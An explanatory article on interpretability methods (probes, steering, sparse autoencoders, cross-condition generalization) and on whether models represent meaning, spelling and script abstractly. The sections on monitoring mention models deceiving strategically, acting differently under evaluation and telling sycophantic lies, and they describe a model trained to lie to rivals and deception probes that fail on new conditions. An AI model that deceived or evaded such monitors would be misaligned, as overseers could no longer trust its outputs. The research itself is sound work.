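# Which properties language models represent abstractly and which stay tied to surface form

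## What does it mean for a language model to represent a property abstractly?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. It turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and changes these lists step by step. The model represents a property of a word, such as its meaning or its first letter, if someone can work that property out from the numbers. The representation is abstract if the pattern of numbers for the property stays the same when irrelevant features change. For example, the pattern that marks a word as the name of a vehicle would be the same for "boat", "BOAT" and the French "bateau". In an item-specific representation, the model stores a separate entry for each word or spelling, and the entries share nothing that would carry over to a new word or spelling.

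The difference matters to people who build monitors, which flag things like harmful intent or deception while a model is in use. Some monitors read the model's internal numbers. Their builders can collect only a limited set of examples, so they need to know how far beyond those examples a pattern holds.

### From text to hidden states

A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model receives each token as an indivisible symbol, so it never receives the letters of "boat". Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and one word can have several entries. *SPARSEUP* (2026) gives the example of "Paris", which can have up to four, with or without the capital letter and with or without a space in front. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) counts eleven entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary.

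Capitals can also change the number of pieces a word is split into. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that Llama 3's tokenizer keeps "running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", while Mistral's splits "RUNNING" into three pieces and Gemma 2's keeps it whole. So a model may well receive "BOAT" as two pieces and "boat" as one. The split that a model's own tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization.

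The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector (a list of numbers) learned during training. In an ordinary model, the model isn't given the word's spelling at this stage. The tokens "boat" and "Boat" have separate embeddings, and the model has to learn any link between them during training. This is why Rabe and colleagues say that models must learn a word's spelling many times over.

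The embedding now passes through a stack of layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each of these parts as reading from the current vector and adding its result back in:

h_next = h + a + f

Here h is the vector that enters the layer, a is what the attention heads add, and f is what the feed-forward block adds. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

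Attention heads move information between positions. In "they sold the old boat", a head can carry information about "old" to the position of "boat". In most current models, heads move information only from earlier positions to later ones. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

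Each part of the model adds to a token's vector, so information stays there unless a later part removes it, and traces of the original token can survive deep into the model. When a word is split into two tokens, neither embedding covers the whole word, so attention heads have to combine the pieces, which they can do only at the last one. Similarly, researchers often read the hidden state of the last token because the model has processed everything before it by then. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) does this for whole prompts.

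### What the model could encode about "boat"

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) also opens with the example of "boat". A boat floats and carries people, and the word "boat" is a singular, lower-case noun that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". Any of these properties could help predict the next token, depending on whether the text is a shipping report, a poem or a spelling lesson. They concern meaning, grammar, spelling and sound, with grammar falling between meaning and surface form.

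| Kind of property | What it concerns | In the case of "boat" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | what the word means | a vehicle that floats |
| Grammatical (intermediate) | word class, number, tense | a singular common noun |
| Phonological | how the word sounds | rhymes with "coat" |
| Orthographic | how the word is spelled | starts with "b", has four letters, all lower case |
| Token-level | how the tokenizer split it | one token or two |

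Surface form covers the letters, script, layout and tokens of a text, as opposed to its meaning. Well-chosen pairs of words show that meaning, sound and surface form can vary separately. "Boat" and "ship" are close in meaning but share neither sound nor spelling. "Boat" and "note" rhyme, though their endings are spelled differently. "Boat" and "BOAT" differ only in case and tokens.

Grammar is harder to classify because it is tied to both meaning and spelling. Nouns tend to name things, while endings such as "-ed" and "-s" mark grammar in the spelling. Word class also depends on the sentence: "boat" is a noun in "the boat" and a verb in "they boat on the lake". The token is the same in both, so any difference in its hidden state must come from the words before it. But that difference is more than a copy of information about those words. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) used the same tokens in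 two grammatical classes and isolated the part of the hidden state specific to each combination of word and class. In all six models, the preceding context alone accounted for only a small share of that part at the deepest layer.

All these properties are stored in the same vector and interfere with each other. Feucht and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of Llama 2 support arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. With raw hidden states, the correct word was nearest to the result 47% of the time. This rose to 80% when they first passed the vectors through the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. The raw hidden states therefore already contained the relation between capitals and countries, mixed with information unrelated to geography.

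### Three tools: probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually look for a property with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b, giving a score w·h + b. A high score might mean "vehicle" and a low one "not a vehicle". A property is linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover it. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might learn to compute the property itself, which would reveal little about the model.

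Even a simple probe's accuracy is evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds a baseline. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a simple probe to predict the sounds of English words from the embeddings of a small Llama 3.2 model. It was right for about 96% of single-token words, but the same kind of probe on randomly generated embeddings, which hold no information about sound, still reached 42%.

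Steering changes the hidden state by adding a chosen vector during the computation, to see whether the output shifts. McLaughlin and colleagues asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet", subtracted the probe's direction for the vowel in "leet" and added its direction for the vowel in "let". As they strengthened the change, the model's answers tended to move from rhymes with "leet" to words with the vowel in "let". A probe alone could not have shown that these directions affect the output, since information can be present in a hidden state without affecting what the model does.

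Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to name the property beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns many directions and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a sparse autoencoder feature, and researchers find out what it responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) includes two well-known examples. One, in the small model Pythia-70M, responds to words beginning with "w". The other, in Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it makes the model's output focus more on the bridge. So a feature that is easy to interpret may track either spelling or meaning.

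### Accessible is not the same as reused

If a probe separates vehicles from animals without error, the property is linearly accessible, but the model may still use different codes for "vehicle" across different words and spellings. An example with four words and two imaginary models shows why.

| Word | Model with separate entries | Model with a shared code |
|---|---|---|
| boat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
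| goat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| BOAT | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| GOAT | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) |

In the model with separate entries, a probe with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) separates the words perfectly, scoring both forms of "boat" at 1 and both forms of "goat" at −1. But a probe trained only on the lower-case words learns the weights (1, −1, 0, 0), which score both "BOAT" and "GOAT" at zero, so it can't tell them apart. In the model with a shared code, the first number represents vehicle or animal and the second represents lower or upper case. A probe trained only on lower-case words in this model learns to read the first number, so it also classifies the upper-case words correctly.

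Neuroscientists have made the same point. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) considers a population of neurons whose activity is random for each experimental condition. With enough neurons and little noise, a linear classifier can separate any grouping of the conditions, but if it is trained on some conditions and tested on the rest, it does no better than chance. An ordinary held-out test would miss this failure because it uses new recordings of the same conditions, which look much like the training recordings. The team also found that neurons in monkeys represented several variables in an abstract format while a linear classifier could still read many other groupings, so high accessibility does not rule out abstraction.

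How much does a partly shared code cost? Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give an estimate for a network that sees squares and circles in red and blue. They take the direction from circle to square among the red shapes, u_red, and the same direction among the blue ones, u_blue. Their abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. For a probe that learns shape from red examples only, the error on blue ones is approximately

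error ≈ Φ(−α · ‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖u_blue‖ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction. Suppose that ‖u_blue‖ / 2σ is 3, a comfortable separation. With α = 1 the probe errs about once in 700 cases. With α = 0.5 it errs in 7% of cases, with α = 0.2 in 27%, and with α = 0 it is tossing a coin. Even this is a little generous, because the formula re-centres the scores on the blue shapes, and a monitor with a fixed threshold gets no such help when the wording changes.

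Yang and colleagues say that real networks seldom reach a score of 1. In Gemma 4, an open model from Google, they measured 18 bilingual contrasts, such as English against Spanish, using 80 word pairs for each. Removing one nonlinear step from the computation raised all 18 scores, so none could have been 1 beforehand.

A representation can keep all its information and still be hard to reuse. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applied reversible changes of coordinates to the vectors of one fixed representation, so no information was lost. The more these changes varied from example to example, the less a reader could reuse without being given the change applied to each one. Providing that information and undoing the change restored performance completely. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, accordingly measure decoding and transfer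 to new conditions separately.

### The linear representation hypothesis and why monitors lean on it

Much of this research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of hidden states. Under this hypothesis, a concept is more strongly present the farther the hidden state extends along its direction, and the same direction can be used both to detect the concept and to manipulate it, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains.

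The hypothesis has a strong version, that all or nearly all features are directions, and a weak version, that some are. The strong version looks false if taken literally. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be treated as an exception.

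Their remedy is to limit the claim to one feature, model, layer and dataset. A model trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for black and white stones, which researchers tried first, reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for "my" and "your" stones reached 99%.

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two meanings in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can read each feature back out. If k features are active at a time, the number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to k when any method can be used to read the features, but roughly with k² when they must be linearly accessible.

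The vector that adds a feature and the vector that reads it can also point in different directions. A good probe for "cat" has to ignore "happy", so it must be at right angles to the vector for "happy", even if the vector for "cat" is not. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, and that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

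Monitoring needs the hypothesis because reading a model's output may not be enough. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) argues for probes that read internal states directly, because models can deceive strategically or change their behaviour during evaluation. Someone who trains a probe on examples of deception expects it to recognise deception in new conversations. This expectation is reasonable if all instances of deception share one direction.

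Accessibility alone does not justify the linear representation hypothesis. As Yang and colleagues note, the formal definition counts a concept as linear only if its direction is the same across contexts (α = 1). Accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind, the most familiar evidence for a probe, cannot establish this. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the papers they reviewed invoke the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools, often without testing it for the feature being studied. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) raises the same doubt about deception probes, noting that a direction may capture a stable concept or only a correlation that holds in a certain context. For example, a probe trained on lies in polite English prose may have found a direction for lying in general or one that works only for lies in such prose,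 and testing it on more of the same prose cannot distinguish the two.

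## How can abstraction be told apart from memorised cases?

A probe that scores well may have found a code that the model shares across many words and wordings. It may instead have memorised facts about each word, combined separate codes for different kinds of case, or learned a cue that happened to accompany the property in training. No single experiment rules out all three alternatives. In rough order from weaker to stronger tests, researchers compare the probe with baselines, try it on new conditions, use examples where two cues conflict, remove directions from the hidden state, steer the model, and give the model words that don't exist.

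### Baselines and control tasks

Random embeddings, like those McLaughlin and colleagues used, show how much a probe can learn without any help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a second baseline, the control task. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 word classes. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random class. "Boat" might become an adverb, and it would then count as an adverb in every sentence. Knowledge of English is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

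selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested two probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second can memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it can learn real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes their labels easier to memorise.

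There are two main objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while a control task gives it one fixed label. The best solver is therefore a pure memoriser, and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its probe reached 74% on a control task, although other tests had suggested that this probe could learn very little by itself. The model's representation presumably helped, since it carries the identity of each word, so low selectivity isn't always due to the probe.

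A control task guards only against the shortcut it imitates. When a property belongs to a pair of neighbouring words, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, assign the random label to the pair. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was position. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would recover the answer. States from early in the chain did so more often, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. The control shuffled labels among states at the same position, which made position just as useful for predicting the shuffled labels, and all 50 probes still beat their controls.

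A low score may also mean that the experimenter probed the wrong hidden states, rather than that the model doesn't represent the property. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone. Selectivity was higher for every property when a word's hidden state was taken from sentences than when the word was presented alone.

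### Testing on new conditions

Baselines can show that a probe relies on the model's representations, but not that the model represents a property the same way across conditions. Testing that requires evaluating the probe on conditions absent from its training, where a condition is a combination of properties, such as "harmful and phrased as a question". Bernardi and colleagues define cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) as the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on some conditions and tested on others, averaged over the possible ways of splitting them. They count a variable as abstract if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions were placed at random in the representation space.

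Suppose that a model's hidden states have three entries, and that the third one records whether a request is an imperative or a question.

| Request | Model with separate codes | Model with a shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Benign imperative | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful imperative | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Benign question | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Harmful question | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

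In the model with separate codes, a probe trained on all four requests can classify them all correctly by adding the first two numbers. A probe trained only on imperatives learns to use the first number. This is 0 for both questions, so the probe classifies both as benign and scores 50%. The direction from benign to harmful is (1, 0, 0) among imperatives and (0, 1, 0) among questions, and the cosine between them is 0. The model with a shared code differs only in that harmful questions are at (1, 0, 1). Both directions are therefore (1, 0, 0), their cosine is 1, and the probe trained on imperatives classifies the questions perfectly.

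The parallelism score measures this second aspect, the agreement between directions. To compute it, researchers pair each condition on one side of the distinction with one on the other side and subtract their average hidden states. They then average the cosines between the resulting vectors:

parallelism score = the highest average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all ways of pairing the conditions

It is 0 for the first toy model and 1 for the second. With two vectors and a fixed pairing, it equals the abstraction score α of Yang and colleagues.

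Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to neural activity in monkeys that had to work out which of two unannounced rules was in force. The task had eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Just after an image appeared, a classifier could read the current rule from one part of the prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, but the rule's CCGP was at chance. To check the measures on a case where the answer was known, the team trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and as large or small. A classifier could read all 35 groupings of the digits from the last hidden layer, but only the two groupings the network had been trained to identify had a CCGP above chance.

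They also found that CCGP for the rule was significantly lower when the monkeys made errors, while ordinary decoding accuracy was not. This is weaker evidence that abstraction matters for behaviour than the difference in significance suggests. In two of the three brain areas, decoding accuracy fell nearly as much as CCGP on average, but the falls were not significant because the estimates were much noisier.

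### Two explanations for failed transfer

A probe can fail on new conditions even when the model has a shared code, because the probe may have picked up an easier cue instead.

In a third toy model, the first number is a shared code for harm, the second counts violent words and the third again records the wording. Benign imperatives are at (0, 0, 0) and harmful ones, full of violent words, are at (1, 3, 0). Benign questions are at (0, 1, 1), because people ask how to kill a frozen program, and harmful questions, politely phrased, are at (1, 0, 1). A probe trained on the imperatives will typically use the weights (1, 3, 0) and a threshold of 5, halfway between their two scores. It gives the benign question 3 and the harmful question 1, so it calls both benign and its accuracy is 50%, as in the model with separate codes. The cosine between the harm directions for imperatives and questions is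 also low, at −0.45. The first number alone would still classify all four requests correctly.

We can separate the explanations by training a probe on several wordings at once, chosen so that the suspected cues vary, and then testing it on a wording left out of training. If the wordings share a code, training should steer the probe away from the count of violent words, which no longer predicts harm, and the probe should succeed on the new wording. If the codes are separate, the probe can learn every wording in its training set and still fail on the new one. Testing on the same mixture of wordings can't separate the explanations, because a probe trained on all of them scores perfectly in all three toy models. Success on a left-out wording is good evidence of a shared code, but failure is weaker evidence against one, because the training wordings may all have had some other cue in common.

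Research on truthfulness has run into this problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on all their datasets did well on all of them. They concluded that a general direction existed and that the narrower probes had not recovered it.

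Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Their probes predicted whether a model's answers were correct on seven datasets, from trivia to mathematics. Even a probe trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A probe trained on all seven did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of seven separate probes. The same thing happens in the model with separate codes, where (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) add up to the perfect joint probe (1, 1, 0).

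In this dispute, results on the left-out datasets are more informative than the success of joint training, which fits both explanations. Ying and colleagues allow that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. But Azizian and colleagues also rely on ordinary cosines, which can make two probes look almost unrelated even when they agree along the directions in which the data vary most. In Ying and colleagues' data, the hidden states had 8,192 entries but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and the rest mostly added noise to the cosine. A cosine weighted by how much the data vary along each direction explained 98% of the variance in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

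### Splits in which two cues conflict

If the experimenter can name the rival cue, they can test for it more directly with a conflict split, in which the property and the cue agree in the training examples but disagree in the test examples. The probe's errors then show which of the two it learned.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built such a split from a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are therefore always the same in conversations with allies and always opposite in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on the ally conversations to find the true bit gets exactly the same labels as a probe trained to find the required answer, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

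Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. As a detector of the required answer, the same probe would have scored 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the truth was still linearly accessible, and the first probe's failure did not show that the model had learned to hide it.

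The second probe had more training examples, some of them from rival conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. It may also have detected a leftover copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the experiment shows that probes can do equally well in ordinary validation but generalise very differently. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

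### Removing a direction and retraining

Researchers can also erase what a probe has found and see what is left. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier with weights w and subtract from each hidden state its component along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

After the researchers remove a linear classifier's direction from the vectors, that classifier gives every example the same score. They then train a new classifier on the modified vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

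One round of removal is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. In the toy model with separate codes, a new classifier still gets three of the four requests right after the joint probe's direction (1, 1, 0) is removed. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word embeddings that a linear classifier could sort into male-associated and female-associated words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. The method makes a property inaccessible to linear classifiers without necessarily deleting it.

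A useful test for abstraction is to erase what a probe learned in one condition and check whether this also erases the property in another. Ying and colleagues used a version of this method to sort truth directions by how widely they apply. They first extracted and removed directions that worked on all their datasets. The best of these directions had accuracies from 85% to 100%. They then removed directions that only some datasets shared, and still found directions that were accurate on one dataset and near chance on the others. A model can therefore have both general and specific codes for the same property, and which one a probe finds depends on the data used to train the probe.

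### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A shared code might still have no effect on the model's behaviour. Each part of a model reads only some directions in the hidden state, so information can lie along a direction that no later part reads. That information may be left over from the input or be a by-product of another computation. A probe still finds it because the probe is trained to detect it.

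*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it with iterative nullspace projection and checking whether the model's word predictions get worse. It found that models don't necessarily use the properties that probes predict accurately. The method needs a control, because removing any set of directions may hurt the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than removing the property did. This didn't happen with two newer, more precise removal methods.

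Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate from the hidden state how many brackets were open, but removing the directions it used had almost no effect on accuracy. When they blocked the attention link from a closing bracket to the bracket it should match, accuracy over long distances fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random link. The models may still make some use of the probe's directions, since further tests suggested that the attention head relied on some of them to find its target. These models had only two layers with one head each, and large models may behave differently.

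Steering tests whether a model uses a direction by adding it instead of removing it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a property and steering with it make a stronger test together than either does alone. Steering becomes a test of abstraction if the experimenter takes the vector from one condition and adds it in another. In the toy model with a shared code, adding the harm direction from imperatives to a benign question gives (1, 0, 1), the state of a harmful question. In the model with separate codes, the same addition also gives (1, 0, 1), but no request produces that state.

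Steering results can count against general codes. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, most of the specific truth directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The test covered only factual knowledge, which may have favoured the specific directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe into sparse autoencoder features and found that the features best aligned with the probe were not the best at changing the model's behaviour. Features chosen using information about their activity flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as the best-aligned features.

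A poor probe score also doesn't show that a hidden state is irrelevant to a model's answer. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer hidden states changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count from those states.

### Invented words

A model can't have memorised the properties of a word that wasn't in its training data. If it handles an invented word correctly, for instance by putting the right choice of "a" or "an" before it, that suggests it is applying something it learned from other words. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the tokens inside an invented word are familiar and the word may closely resemble a real one. Experimenters can reduce this problem by giving invented words roles that can't be predicted from their spelling.

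*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses both invented words and a conflict split to test a probe that detects which of two things causes the other. When trained on examples that agree with common sense, the probe also worked on examples that contradict it, and vice versa, so it wasn't relying only on which causes are plausible. It also mostly transferred to a dataset of invented words, scoring about 0.84 and 0.91 on two kinds of question, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for probes trained on that dataset.

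In June 2026, Zeng and Wang combined invented words with the two measures from neuroscience. In each session, a model saw four words, such as "baf" and "zir", and had to answer "left" or "right" to each. A correct answer earned $25 or $5, depending on the word, and a wrong one earned nothing. After 15 to 32 trials, all the correct answers swapped without warning. A model that stores a separate answer for each word has to relearn all four, while a model that represents the current rule can switch all four answers after one mistake.

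The study's open models were eleven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and each played 30 sessions. Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the next word it was given after the first mistake. They then compared how the hidden states encoded the word and the rule. To compute CCGP for the rule, they trained a classifier on one pair of words and tested it on another.

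| What the classifier reads | Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | Decoding accuracy | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| The word | CCGP | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| The word | Parallelism score | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| The rule | Decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| The rule | CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| The rule | Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The code for the word was almost perfectly abstract in sessions with and without inference. Only the code for the rule correlated with success at the task, and the difference was a matter of degree, because the rule carried over to new words fairly well even in sessions without inference.

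Zeng and Wang trained models in two ways to test whether the geometry contributes to inference. Training on the task with other invented words raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76%, and also raised CCGP and the parallelism score for the rule. They then trained models only to make the directions for rule, answer and reward more parallel, without training them to predict text. That raised the share to 43%. This second kind of training improved accuracy on the first new word by 21 percentage points when applied only to the higher layers, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when applied only to the lower layers. These results are fairly strong evidence that a shared code helps the models switch rules. However, the second kind of training sorted hidden states by the true rule, so part of the gain may have come from learning to tell the rules apart rather than from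 the parallel directions.

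## Does the representation of meaning survive a change of wording, script or language?

Recent experiments suggest that much of a model's representation of meaning stays the same when a sentence's wording, script or language changes, at least in larger models. But wording also strongly affects hidden states. A sentence's hidden state can be closer to that of a sentence that reuses its words with a different meaning than to that of its own paraphrase.

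### One sentence in two alphabets

Changing the script is the cleanest test because it replaces the tokens but keeps the words and their order. Serbian allows this test because Serbs write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss. For example, "dobro jutro" (good morning) becomes "добро јутро".

In March 2026, Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to test five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The material was 30 triplets, each made up of a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both forms of Serbian. At three or four layers of each model, Karne took the hidden state of the last token and used a sparse autoencoder to find which of 65,536 features were active. The similarity of two sentences is the overlap between their sets of active features:

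overlap = features active for both sentences / features active for at least one

If two sentences activate 100 features each, an overlap of 0.58 means they share about 73 features, and an overlap of 0.28 means they share about 44.

| Sentences compared | Smallest model | Largest model | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
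| Sentence and paraphrase, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, same script | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated sentences, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

On average, the representations of the same sentence in two scripts overlap far more (0.58) than those of two unrelated sentences (0.28). The overlap is still 0.47 when the wording changes as well. Karne takes this as evidence that the overlap doesn't come from memorised pairings, because training texts would rarely contain a sentence in one script together with its paraphrase in the other.

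The results differ greatly with model size, which the averages don't show. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two scripts overlaps barely more than two unrelated sentences in one script, so script matters about as much as content. In the largest model, the same sentence in two scripts overlaps by 0.65, while unrelated sentences overlap by 0.21 whether or not they share a script. Karne also reports that a change of script alters the features less than a paraphrase does. That holds for the models with at least 4 billion parameters, but the reverse is true in the smallest model.

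Karne read only the last token, which may be a flaw. If the sentences end in full stops, that token is the same in both scripts, and part of the overlap comes from the punctuation. Karne doesn't say whether they do. The paper describes the two scripts as sharing no tokens, which would rule out a shared full stop, but this may refer only to words. A shared full stop would also raise the overlap of unrelated sentences, so it can't explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.28. But it would limit what the result means, because the hidden state at a full stop summarises the sentence and may carry weaker traces of the script than the hidden states at the words.

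The study also used only 30 machine-translated sentences, one family of models and one type of sparse autoencoder, and Karne didn't intervene on the shared features to test whether the models use them.

### Adding Russian and English

Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) addresses some of these limits. It uses 300 sentences from news, travel and instructional texts, with paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected. It covers every layer of the largest Gemma 3 model and adds Russian, which allows a change of language without a change of alphabet.

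| What changes | Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| All three | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |

The sentences in the last pair share only their meaning, and their overlap is three times that of unrelated English and Russian sentences (0.13). This overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The figure for language is probably inflated, since Serbian and Russian are related and have many similar words. All the overlaps were lower in Llama 3.1 8B (0.48 for script), but the general pattern was the same.

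The English examples printed in this study end in full stops. When Karne averaged over all tokens instead of using only the last one, the four comparisons kept their order. But the averages were erratic across layers and didn't cleanly separate related from unrelated sentences, so the clear gap to the baseline depends on using the last token.

Overlap between sets gives little information about any single feature, so Karne picked individual features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Another language model had labelled each feature based on the texts that activated it most, and Karne kept the features whose labels described content. One feature at layer 40, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active for a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

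At layer 53 of 62, the features failed to respond to 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of sentences in Latin-script Serbian and 35% in Cyrillic Serbian. At layer 16, they failed to respond to about 21% of Serbian sentences in both scripts. Karne suggests that training data is the cause. Serbian accounts for well under 1% of web pages, and most Serbian text online is in Latin letters.

The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to the selection, which guaranteed that every feature worked in English and Russian, and partly due to loose labels. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found the labelled concept, at least in part, in only 58% of the sentences. But the selection doesn't affect the gap between the two Serbian scripts, and loose labels can't explain why a feature responds to a sentence in one script and not in the other. A miss may still be less serious than it looks, since a more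 general feature could have responded instead.

### Evidence that script divides the representation

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They looked for neurons and sparse autoencoder features that respond mainly to one language, then transcribed texts in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and searched again. The units found for native-script and romanised text mostly overlapped by less than 0.3. Romanised text also shared almost no units with English, despite the common alphabet. The separation was just as clear in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanised text reasonably well.

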